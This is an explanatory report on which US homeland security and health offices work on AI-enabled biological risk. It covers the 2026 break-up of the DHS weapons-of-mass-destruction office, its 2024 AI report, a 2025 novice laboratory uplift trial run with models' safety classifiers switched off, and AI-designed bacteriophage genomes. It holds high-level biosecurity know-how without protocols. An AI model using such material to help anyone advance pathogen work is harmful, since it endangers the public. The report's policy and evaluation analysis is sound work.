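# US homeland security and health biodefense offices as partners on AI-enabled biological risk

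## What AI-enabled biological risk is, and which federal offices work on it

AI-enabled biological risk is the increase in the chance or severity of a biological disaster that comes from the use of AI systems. The disaster might be deliberate, as when someone makes and releases a pathogen, or accidental, as when a laboratory loses control of one. The term covers only the risk that AI adds, because epidemics also occur naturally and governments ran biological weapons programs long before machine learning existed.

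No single US agency is in charge of AI-enabled biological risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) do most of the civilian, defensive work, and a standards agency, the police, the military and the White House do the rest. Researchers, charities and AI companies that want to reduce the risk need partners in government because they have no power to inspect laboratories or see classified intelligence. The offices they could work with differ greatly in what they can do.

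### Chat models and biological models

Two kinds of software cause the concern. General chat models, also called large language models, learn mostly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. The worry is that they can advise a person, for instance by explaining a technical paper or suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences to predict or design molecules. The worry with these is that they could produce something no human expert would have come up with.

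The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior officials, makes the same distinction. Its paper *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* concludes that language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process", while biological design tools can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

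Laboratory results support the design half of that claim. In a *Science* paper summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*, Samuel King and colleagues trained models on millions of natural genomes and used them to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. A mixture of the new viruses also quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural bacteriophage, a medically useful result. These results don't show that a model can design a virus that infects people, but whole-genome design had not been possible before.

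For chat models, the key measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources such as internet search. The evidence on uplift is more mixed. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This finding concerns models from 2025 and is compatible with the Commission's view, since guidance can be meaningful and still often wrong.

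The distinction between chat models and biological models matters for choosing a partner. A handful of large companies build the leading chat models, and an evaluator can learn a lot by asking the models questions. Biological models often come from university groups, who may publish them for anyone to download, and judging their output takes biologists and sometimes a laboratory. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats governing general-purpose models and governing biological AI tools as separate problems, with separate recommendations.

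### From an idea to a release

Either kind of model produces information, as a written answer or a biological sequence. To cause a deliberate release, someone who intends harm must still settle on a plan, choose or design an agent, obtain the organism or its DNA, get it to work in a laboratory, produce enough of it, and release it. These steps require different skills and materials, and failure at any one of them can end the attempt. An accidental release involves fewer additional steps because a legitimate laboratory has already done most of the work.

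Chat models mainly help with planning and troubleshooting lab work, while biological models mainly help with design. Neither produces physical material, which is why much US policy focuses on the purchase of synthetic DNA, the step where a design becomes a physical object and the seller can still check the order and the customer. This check is called synthesis screening.

The steps can become easier, though. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation alongside AI among the changes that bring capabilities once limited to states within reach of new actors. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Severance and Jordan point out that benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, put some of the work outside controls on commercial suppliers.

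After a release, government must also detect the outbreak, find out who caused it, treat the sick and keep hospitals supplied. AI can help with much of this, and the Commission wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and devices) and microbial forensics, as well as in model evaluation and better screening. Several offices are responsible for this work.

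### Who does what

In DHS, the obvious office to contact first used to be the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together. DHS broke it up in 2026 with the agreement of Congress. The Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research arm, owns the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists study how dangerous agents behave and analyze samples from suspected biological crimes.

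HHS handles the medical side. Its Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) prepares for and manages health emergencies, and within ASPR, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop medical countermeasures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track disease. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture regulate laboratories that hold select agents, the federally listed pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess.

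Outside both departments, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose staff test advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The FBI investigates biological crimes. The Pentagon runs its own biodefense programs, primarily to protect troops, and the White House sets policy for all federal agencies.

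| Office | Home | Work that bears on AI and biology |
|---|---|---|
| CWMD (until 2026) | DHS | Planning, detection and local preparedness against CBRN threats |
| Science and Technology Directorate, with NBACC | DHS | Research on biological threats; forensic analysis |
| ASPR, with BARDA | HHS | Emergency response; money for vaccines, drugs and tests |
| CDC | HHS | Disease surveillance; regulation of select agents |
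| NIST, with CAISI | Commerce | Screening standards; tests of AI models |
| FBI | Justice | Investigation; reports of suspicious DNA orders |
| Pentagon | Defense | Protection of troops; military biodefense research |
| White House | Executive Office of the President | National policy; coordination; the budget request |

Responsibilities can shift between departments. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on synthesis screening, NSTM-6. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software, while federal authorities such as the FBI will receive reports of flagged orders. Before that, ASPR, an agency within HHS, hosted the public page for the government's 2024 screening framework, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which carried a notice that a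 replacement was coming. Anyone who had built relationships only at HHS would have seen the technical decisions move to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

### What a partner could supply

Threat knowledge is the first thing many AI companies need from government partners. To decide whether a model's answer is dangerous, an evaluator needs some idea of what a capable attacker lacks, and part of that knowledge is classified. Government partners can also help with the related work of testing models. Their laboratories can handle biological agents that almost no AI company could or should keep, and a government tester does not depend on selling the model.

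Only a public body can legally require an unwilling firm to follow a rule. Few private investors will pay for a vaccine against a disease that may never appear, so a public funder like BARDA can create a market for it.

Outsiders can build some standing with Congress themselves, for example through an open letter with well-connected signatories. On June 4, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined life scientists, security experts and manufacturers of synthetic DNA in a letter calling for a law to require DNA synthesis screening. Its co-organizers included scholars at FAI, the policy organization that published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

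Yet prominent signatures did not quickly produce a statute. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes rare bipartisan agreement on screening and industry support for it, but still counts congressional gridlock among the obstacles. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging lawmakers to merge a Senate and a House bill and pass the combined bill in the next Congress. Support from an office that committee staff already trust, and whose experts they call when drafting bills, could help a campaign more than another famous signature.

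### Four questions for any office

An office's mandate, legal authority, technical capacity and stability help determine whether it would make a good partner. An office that is strong on one of these is not much more likely to be strong on the others.

An office's mandate is what a law or presidential order charges it to do. A mandate can name AI outright or cover it only by implication, as when an office must prevent biological attacks by any means. An implied mandate lets willing staff take up the subject, but also lets their successors drop it.

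An office's legal authority is what it can make other people do. Some offices can bind everyone, while others can only attach conditions to federal money or persuade. NSTM-6 relies on funding conditions. Researchers who take federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers or risk losing that funding, but privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. In a 2026 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked what additional statutory authority, if any, the science office needed from Congress. One answer already proposed is S. 3741, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers and would order an assessment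 of existing federal biosecurity authorities. The call for an assessment suggests that Cotton does not regard the current allocation of authority as settled.

Technical capacity covers staff, laboratories, data and computing power. To work on AI-enabled biological risk, an office needs people who understand pathogens and people who understand machine learning, and the two groups should preferably consult each other. An office can have legal authority but lack this capacity. For example, US border agents can seize suspect biological material, but engineered DNA in an unlabeled tube is hard to recognize by sight, and according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, agents lack standard protocols to identify such material.

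Stability means how secure the office's budget and existence are. Judging it requires knowing some budget terms, because press reports often describe a proposed closure as if it had already happened.

### Requests, appropriations and authorizations

The President sends Congress a nonbinding budget request for each federal fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. In its fiscal 2026 request, the administration proposed ending a set of Regional Catastrophic Preparedness Grants and dismantling CWMD. Congress funded the grants anyway but agreed to dismantle CWMD, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). Requests can also change sharply from one year to the next. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the fiscal 2027 request would make CWMD a distinct office again, this time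 within the DHS cybersecurity agency.

An enacted appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money. It can also include binding instructions on how the agency may or may not use the money, and an explanatory statement explains Congress's intent in more detail. Most DHS money expires after one to five years. For example, the explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* makes $14.05 million available to the department's Office of Health Security for two fiscal years. An office with two-year money can sign a research contract more easily than one that must spend everything by September.

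When Congress has not agreed on appropriations in time, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically continues funding at the previous level and under the previous conditions. These resolutions are usually temporary, but in fiscal 2025 DHS ran on one for the whole year, for only the second time in its history, and mostly under terms that Congress had written for 2024. A full-year resolution protects an office from cuts by Congress, but it also tends to keep the office from changing, which is awkward when the technology at issue changes every few months.

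An authorization is a law that creates an office or program and defines its powers, sometimes with an end date. The 2018 statute that authorized CWMD, reproduced in part on govinfo, the government's online archive, moved the functions, staff and budget of earlier DHS offices into it. CWMD needed reauthorization in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the reauthorization, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. CWMD kept working, with just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, because an office whose authorization has lapsed can survive as long as Congress keeps funding it, though the lapse makes it an easier target. An authorization can also outlast its office. Coyle noted in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) that the section of the US Code providing for CWMD and its assistant secretary still stood after the break-up, and he argued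 that Congress now needed to rewrite it.

### The appeal and the limits of a defensive civilian mandate

People worried about AI have good reasons to prefer civilian defenders. Research on how a pathogen spreads can serve protection or attack, as can a list of a model's most dangerous biological abilities, and outsiders often cannot tell which is intended. Giving such a list to an office that works to prevent attacks and has no weapons mission is less likely to feed an arms race than giving it to a military. Civilian offices can also publish more of what they learn, and they routinely deal with universities, hospitals and companies. Critics reply that involving any homeland security agency risks securitization, which means presenting a problem as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures.

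The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) had a clear defensive mission, which was to help the country prepare for CBRN attacks and to find dangerous materials before anyone could bring them in or use them. But HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* reports that the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that the office "may be struggling with its mission", after the *Los Angeles Times* spoke with more than 30 current and former DHS employees and contractors. The letter relied on press interviews rather than an audit, so it does not prove the problems it alleges, but it does show that the people who oversaw the office had doubts years before anyone moved to close it.

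An office's influence depends heavily on its leader's rank and on attention from the White House. An assistant secretary led CWMD. Coyle expects the civil-service coordinator who now oversees its scattered functions to have much less influence in the department, although he thinks some of the transfers, such as moving the training programs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, make practical sense. White House attention is not dependable. The *Washington Post* reported in 2026 that the administration's biodefense team had dwindled, and the new screening policy came out 15 months after the deadline in the President's executive order.

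## The DHS weapons-of-mass-destruction office, from its founding in 2017 to its break-up in 2026

Before 2026, CWMD was the natural first contact for an AI company that wanted to talk to DHS about biological risk. It wrote the department's 2024 report on how AI might change the threats the office covered. But it drew criticism for much of its existence, and after 2023 it had no secure legal basis.

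### Two offices under one roof

DHS created CWMD in 2017 through an internal reorganization. Congress established the office in statute with *Public Law 115–387*, enacted on December 21, 2018. The law amended the part of the Homeland Security Act that covered the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, replacing that office's name with CWMD's.

Under a transfer clause in the notes to the U.S. Code, the new office absorbed all of the nuclear office and nearly all of the Office of Health Affairs, the department's medical and biodefense staff. It did not take the part of Health Affairs that looked after the health of DHS's own workforce. The nuclear office had 136 employees at the end of September 2018, and the merged office had 198 a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

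The merger combined two different kinds of work. Nuclear detection mostly meant buying machines for other people to operate, such as the portals that check cargo for radiation at ports of entry. The biological work relied more on local health departments and laboratories, whose staff had to decide whether an odd result meant an attack.

The statute, as reproduced on govinfo, made the assistant secretary the Secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction and on coordinating the department's efforts against them. The Secretary could also ask the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies to lend expert staff to CWMD, at DHS's expense. This power was useful to a small office because it gave access to weapons scientists the office could not have hired.

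### Criticism from both parties and from the auditors

In 2019 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that DHS had quietly dismantled or cut back several programs created after September 11, 2001, to detect and prevent terrorism. The House committee's leaders then sent DHS a letter, which their Senate counterparts also signed, according to HSToday. One of the senators was Ron Johnson, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, whose party held the White House. The signers thought the administration had cut too much. They wanted the programs to work, and none of them asked DHS to close the office.

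The staffing record somewhat supports the idea that CWMD had trouble keeping people. The Congressional Research Service compiled the figures below from budget documents and federal personnel data.

| End of fiscal year | Funded positions | Employees on board |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 248 | 198 |
| 2020 | 248 | 234 |
| 2021 | 287 | 246 |
| 2022 | 309 | 249 |
| 2023 | 269 | 229 |
| 2024 | 286 | 223 |
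| 2025 | 286 | 200 |
| March 2026 | – | 137 |

CWMD never filled all its positions. At the end of fiscal 2024, about 22 percent were empty, compared with about 6 percent at the Science and Technology Directorate. Low morale could explain the gap, but so could slow hiring or slow security clearances, so the vacancy rates are weak evidence of how staff felt. Talking Points Memo's figure of "just over 250" federal employees, which circulated in 2025, is close to the 263 full-time jobs in the budget but well above the number of people who worked there.

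The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, repeatedly reviewed the office's programs and summarized its findings in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). In August 2018, GAO found that DHS had not fully integrated its component agencies' chemical defense programs and so risked missing chances to share money and information. CWMD issued a strategy in December 2019, and an implementation plan followed in September 2021.

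GAO had two main complaints about the office's biology work. In May 2021 it found that DHS, in a program to develop new biological detectors, did not follow best practice in judging whether the technology was ready and did not make those judgments before key purchasing decisions. DHS rewrote its guide to these assessments, but by March 2024 it had not shown that its staff were doing them on time. In November 2023 GAO found that the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, whose analysts combine information from many sources to spot outbreaks early, had no clear performance measures or time frames in its strategic plans. GAO made a similar criticism of Securing the Cities, a program that helps selected cities detect nuclear material. CWMD had improved its contact with local partners but had not told them clearly what performance it expected.

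These are fairly ordinary complaints about management. They suggest that an outside partner would have had difficulty finding out whether a CWMD program worked, since the office often had no agreed way to tell. Nothing in them suggests that the work belonged elsewhere, and the problem GAO identified in 2018, that DHS agencies were each doing chemical defense on their own, is if anything a reason to have a central office.

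### The end date

CWMD's authorizing statute included a clause under which the office itself, not just its authorization, "shall terminate" five years after December 21, 2018.

Congress first postponed the office's termination date to February 3, 2024, in a stopgap funding bill. In December 2023 the House voted 394 to 0 for a longer extension (Government Executive, *House moves to save DHS office, and hundreds of jobs, from elimination*, 2023). Senator Rand Paul then held up the bill, and CWMD had to rely on its appropriations to keep operating.

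The House's unanimous vote to keep the office did little to save it, because apparently no senator cared enough to spend the time needed to get past one objector. People looking for a durable partner in government should probably give more weight to whether an office has a few committed defenders than to whether it has opponents.

CWMD's approaching end date was a problem for partners well before anyone tried to close the office. In January 2024, its authorization had only a few weeks left. If an AI developer had been deciding then whether to show CWMD a list of its model's most worrying biological abilities, arranging security clearances, a confidentiality agreement and safe storage could easily have taken longer than that. The developer also would not have known who would inherit the list if the office closed.

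The same uncertainty makes it harder to staff an office. An intelligence agency has little reason to lend an analyst for a year to an office that may not last until spring, and a machine-learning specialist with other job offers has little reason to join it. The number of CWMD employees fell after 2022. The office's end date may have contributed, but so may Congress's decision that year to let DHS move some functions out of CWMD.

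Even so, the office could do useful work. It produced the 2024 report on AI after its original end date had passed.

### The closure plans of 2025

In the spring of 2025, Talking Points Memo reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, was about to shut down CWMD and that the decision could come very soon.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office as assistant secretary from 2023 to 2025, argued against closing it in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She wrote that her staff had studied how AI could eventually make it easier for non-state groups to develop such weapons, and had seen demonstrations of commercial farm drones that could spray hundreds of gallons of chemicals in minutes. She added that host cities for the coming World Cup and Olympics would have to look elsewhere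 for equipment and trained people.

DOGE did not close the office that spring, and closing it was legally harder than the press reports implied. Section 872 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary move functions within the department, but the Congressional Research Service notes that since fiscal 2007 Congress has barred DHS from spending money on such reorganizations without explicit permission. The 2022 transfer out of CWMD needed an exception to that bar. The lapsed authorization made the office vulnerable, but the spending bar still protected its functions from a reorganization.

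On May 2, 2025, the administration therefore sent Congress a fiscal 2026 request to dissolve CWMD. The request included a new exception to the spending rule that was wide enough to cover the whole office.

Staff left CWMD while Congress considered the request. The office had 200 employees at the end of September 2025 and 137 at the end of March 2026, almost exactly as many as the nuclear detection office alone had before the merger. Although the spending rule could stop DHS from transferring the office's functions, staff could still leave. An outsider who had built a relationship with CWMD in 2024 might well have lost their contact before the law changed.

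### Two plans in one month

By January 2026, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on how to divide up CWMD. The bill was then delayed for three months for unrelated reasons. Congress removed annual funding for the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement to get the bill through the Senate.

In the meantime the administration changed its plan for where the work should go. Its fiscal 2027 budget request, released on April 3, 2026, would have put most of it in a new office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new office would have handled strategy, risk assessment, threat analysis, research and grants, and would have run the biosurveillance center. Customs and Border Protection would have bought the large radiation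 detectors, and the agencies that use portable detectors would have bought their own.

The Congressional Research Service counts this plan as a second proposal to eliminate CWMD, whereas AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* treats it as keeping a distinct office. Both readings are fair, because CWMD would have lost its separate place in the department but most of its work would have stayed together.

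CISA would have been an odd home for an office that dealt with chemical threats, because the same request would have cut 867 of CISA's positions and ended funding for its existing program on chemical facility security.

The other plan became law 27 days later, on April 30, when the President signed Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026). Section 513 gave DHS the permission it had lacked. The Secretary may reassign the functions of the CWMD assistant secretary, and any other functions of the office, as long as the result is "consistent with" a table in the explanatory statement. The Secretary may also move money that earlier laws had given to CWMD.

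This wording gives the table more force than part of an explanatory statement usually has. The exception covers only transfers that match the table, so DHS could not, for example, use the fiscal 2026 money to move the biosurveillance center to CISA without going back to Congress. A later appropriations law could still adopt the CISA plan.

### Where the money and the work went

The Senate Appropriations Committee published the table, which divides the office's work among seven parts of DHS. The version below groups some of the smaller items.

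| New home | Work transferred | Fiscal 2026 money (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | Risk assessment and detection architecture | $33.2 |
| Office of the Secretary | National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $24.0 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Biological Support Program | $83.7 |
| FEMA | Mission, capability and operational support | $79.0 |
| FEMA | Securing the Cities | $34.5 |
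| FEMA | Training, exercises and readiness | $19.6 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics and detector development | $54.4 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation portals and other detectors | $42.1 |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard, Secret Service | Handheld and portable detectors | $4.6 |

The items add up to about $375 million, roughly 92 percent of CWMD's last full budget, which was $409.4 million for fiscal 2025. FEMA received more than half of the $375 million. Congress kept most of the programs but abolished their shared management.

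The table allocates money but not employees, so it is only a rough guide to where people went. One confirmed transfer is the training group's move to FEMA, which the group's former program manager, Diana Tucker, announced on LinkedIn. Her announcement led Coyle to investigate the closure.

The $79 million for mission, capability and operational support is probably the least secure item. The appropriators told FEMA to propose how to distribute its new support money, and invited it to recommend "efficiencies or reductions" in the programs it was taking over. They wanted the proposal with the fiscal 2027 budget request, but that request had already come out when the law passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the request does not reflect the transfers to FEMA, so the administration's plan for 2027 provides no FEMA money for programs that FEMA now runs.

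The organizations that CWMD staff joined after April have also been shrinking. Between the end of September 2025 and the end of March 2026, DHS headquarters lost about 19 percent of its employees, the Science and Technology Directorate about 23 percent and FEMA about 12 percent.

To keep the separated functions working together, the appropriators directed the Secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The coordinator is a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the career civil service, and is paid from the funds moved to the Secretary's office. The Secretary also had 90 days, until late July, to brief Congress on plans to ensure "no degradation" of CWMD's former functions.

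A career coordinator may have one advantage over an assistant secretary, since a civil servant doesn't have to leave when the administration changes. But Coyle has good reason to expect the post to carry less influence. The statute made the assistant secretary the Secretary's principal adviser and put them in charge of a $400 million budget. The coordinator's post rests on a paragraph in an explanatory statement, and most of the money is now in other agencies' budgets. A coordinator who thinks FEMA is neglecting biological threats can argue with FEMA or complain to the Secretary.

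The founding statute and at least one of the office's accounts still exist on paper. On June 23, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved a spending schedule for CWMD's procurement account, with zero dollars on every line, including those for large and portable detectors. A future Congress could revive the office without starting from nothing, though it would have to deal with the old termination clause.

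### Was breaking it up a mistake?

The argument for dispersal is strongest for nuclear detection. Customs officers operate the radiation portals, so their agency has good reason to buy ones that work and to keep them running. FEMA already runs much of the department's training and many of its grants, and the Science and Technology Directorate exists to do research. A central office that buys equipment for other agencies can easily misjudge what they need. GAO's findings on the detector program show that CWMD was also slow to correct its purchasing habits.

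Callahan's best evidence for a central office is the relationships it supported. Local officials in Seattle told her that the committees overseeing BioWatch, the department's air-monitoring program for biological attacks, were the only place the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She credits that group with first detecting COVID-19 on US soil, though BioWatch was not designed to find it. In Indianapolis, she watched trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida help protect the Indy 500 under an arrangement between CWMD and the local police. She adds that the office cost less than 1 percent of the DHS budget.

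Her examples are anecdotes from someone who ran the office, about programs that Congress has mostly kept. The Seattle committees, for instance, could keep meeting with FEMA's support. Her examples do show that much of the office's value lay in people who knew each other, and moving its funding elsewhere does not transfer those relationships. The loss of almost a third of the staff in the six months to March 2026 probably damaged them more than the reorganization itself.

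The case for keeping the office together was stronger for AI-enabled biological risk than for radiation detectors. Customs and Border Protection is the customer for radiation portals, but no operating agency in DHS is the obvious customer for an analysis of how a language model might help someone make a pathogen. The subject needs someone whose job is to look across the department and to find both a biologist and a machine-learning specialist. The closest successor is the risk assessment group in the Secretary's office, whose $33.2 million also has to pay for the department's detection architecture and the coordinator.

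## The 2024 DHS report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

CWMD's best-known work on AI was a 24-page report to President Biden, which the office finished in April 2024 and DHS published that June. In it, CWMD made a cautious claim about the threat and offered a long list of recommendations, nearly all of which others would have had to carry out.

### The assignment

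On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and how AI could help counter them (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to consult experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside organizations that test models. The resulting report had to assess which types of model might pose CBRN risks and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" their training, deployment, publication and use.

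Soon after the order came out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) asked what framework the experts given this assignment would use to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. There was no agreed way to measure that uplift.

CWMD worked mostly by consulting people. Callahan, its head at the time, said on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. The staff then circulated their findings repeatedly among federal agencies. She described no government tests of the companies' models, so the office, whose own expertise was in the threats, seems to have depended on developers and outside evaluators to learn what the models could do.

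Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that CWMD had concentrated on chemical and biological threats because AI was further along in those fields and some models had already absorbed chemical and biological formulas. The Energy Department, which specializes in nuclear matters, was writing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

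DHS announced the report on April 29, 2024, but the full text became public only on June 21, according to MeriTalk. CWMD faced termination during part of the work, and Callahan later cited the report as proof of the office's value.

### What CWMD found

The report's main finding was that AI lowers the barriers to chemical and biological work for everyone, including people who want to cause harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office's warning of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

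This was a warning about what wide access to AI might do later. Callahan told the podcast that, as of 2024, AI had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and that she wanted guardrails in place before it did. She did not describe the evidence for that judgment. She also said working on the report had left her less worried, partly because turning an idea into a physical weapon was still hard and gave defenders several chances to interrupt the process.

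According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), CWMD noted that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, produced false information or relied on questionable data, but it expected further development to make them more accurate.

Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the office as writing that "known limitations" in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. The office also pointed out that the country had no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research, and that responsibility was spread across many agencies.

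Defense One reported that CWMD also worried about cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and the laboratory's machines or staff do the experiment. An attacker could use one to develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention. The need for laboratory access and skills would otherwise be a serious obstacle.

The order also covered AI's benefits, and CWMD found many. AI could improve disease surveillance and diagnostics, help trace an attack to its source, and help monitor compliance with weapons treaties. Callahan told Nover that her staff already used AI to refine the algorithms in detection equipment and, in their biosurveillance program, to search for signs of biological threats.

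### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in 2026, nearly two years after CWMD finished its report. The paper reports the largest public test so far of whether chat models help beginners in a real laboratory. That test appears to be the trial whose transcripts SecureBio and RAND reviewed.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

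Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus often used in gene therapy research. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

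| Measure | Chat models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people in one group and five in the other achieved the main outcome, a difference that is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The chat-model group's advantage on the cell task was not quite significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The chat-model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and for 21 of them,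 a larger share of the chat-model group than of the other group reached the step.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chat models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chat models slightly hindering novices, having no effect, or more than doubling their chance of success.

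The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could have missed a real one. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The low completion rate is still informative, because the experts who made predictions had expected both groups to do much better. They had also expected chat models to more than double the completion rate.

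The transcripts suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did not do better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chat model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

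The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, but harder in that they could not study at home or ask an expert for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

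The trial's largest limitation is its age, because developers have since released much more capable models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

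### Company classifications and designed viruses

The companies' own risk classifications of the same models sound more alarming. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. It said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

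These classifications are decisions about when to add safeguards. Companies make them under uncertainty, mostly from knowledge tests and probing by experts. The classifications don't measure what a beginner can do in a laboratory. A company can reasonably be unable to rule out a danger that a later trial doesn't find, so the two kinds of evidence don't contradict each other. Because a trial takes months to run and longer to publish, and a company has to classify a model before releasing it, companies will keep making these decisions without a trial of the model in question.

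Biological models need a separate assessment because their most capable users are likely to be experts. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) shows how much expertise whole-genome design took. The team started from ΦX174, a well-studied virus with 11 genes that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. They further trained two general genome models on about 15,000 related genomes. Without this extra training, the models could not reproduce ΦX174 from any of the prompts the team tried. The team then generated thousands of genomes and filtered them with software, some of which they had to write themselves because none of six standard gene-finding programs could identify all of the virus's genes. Of the nearly 300 designs they had synthesized and tested, 16 worked.

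About 95 percent of the designs failed, but the experiment succeeded because the team could test hundreds of them. CWMD had listed high failure rates as a weakness of biological models. Such rates hinder a well-equipped laboratory much less than they hinder a novice with enough material for one or two attempts.

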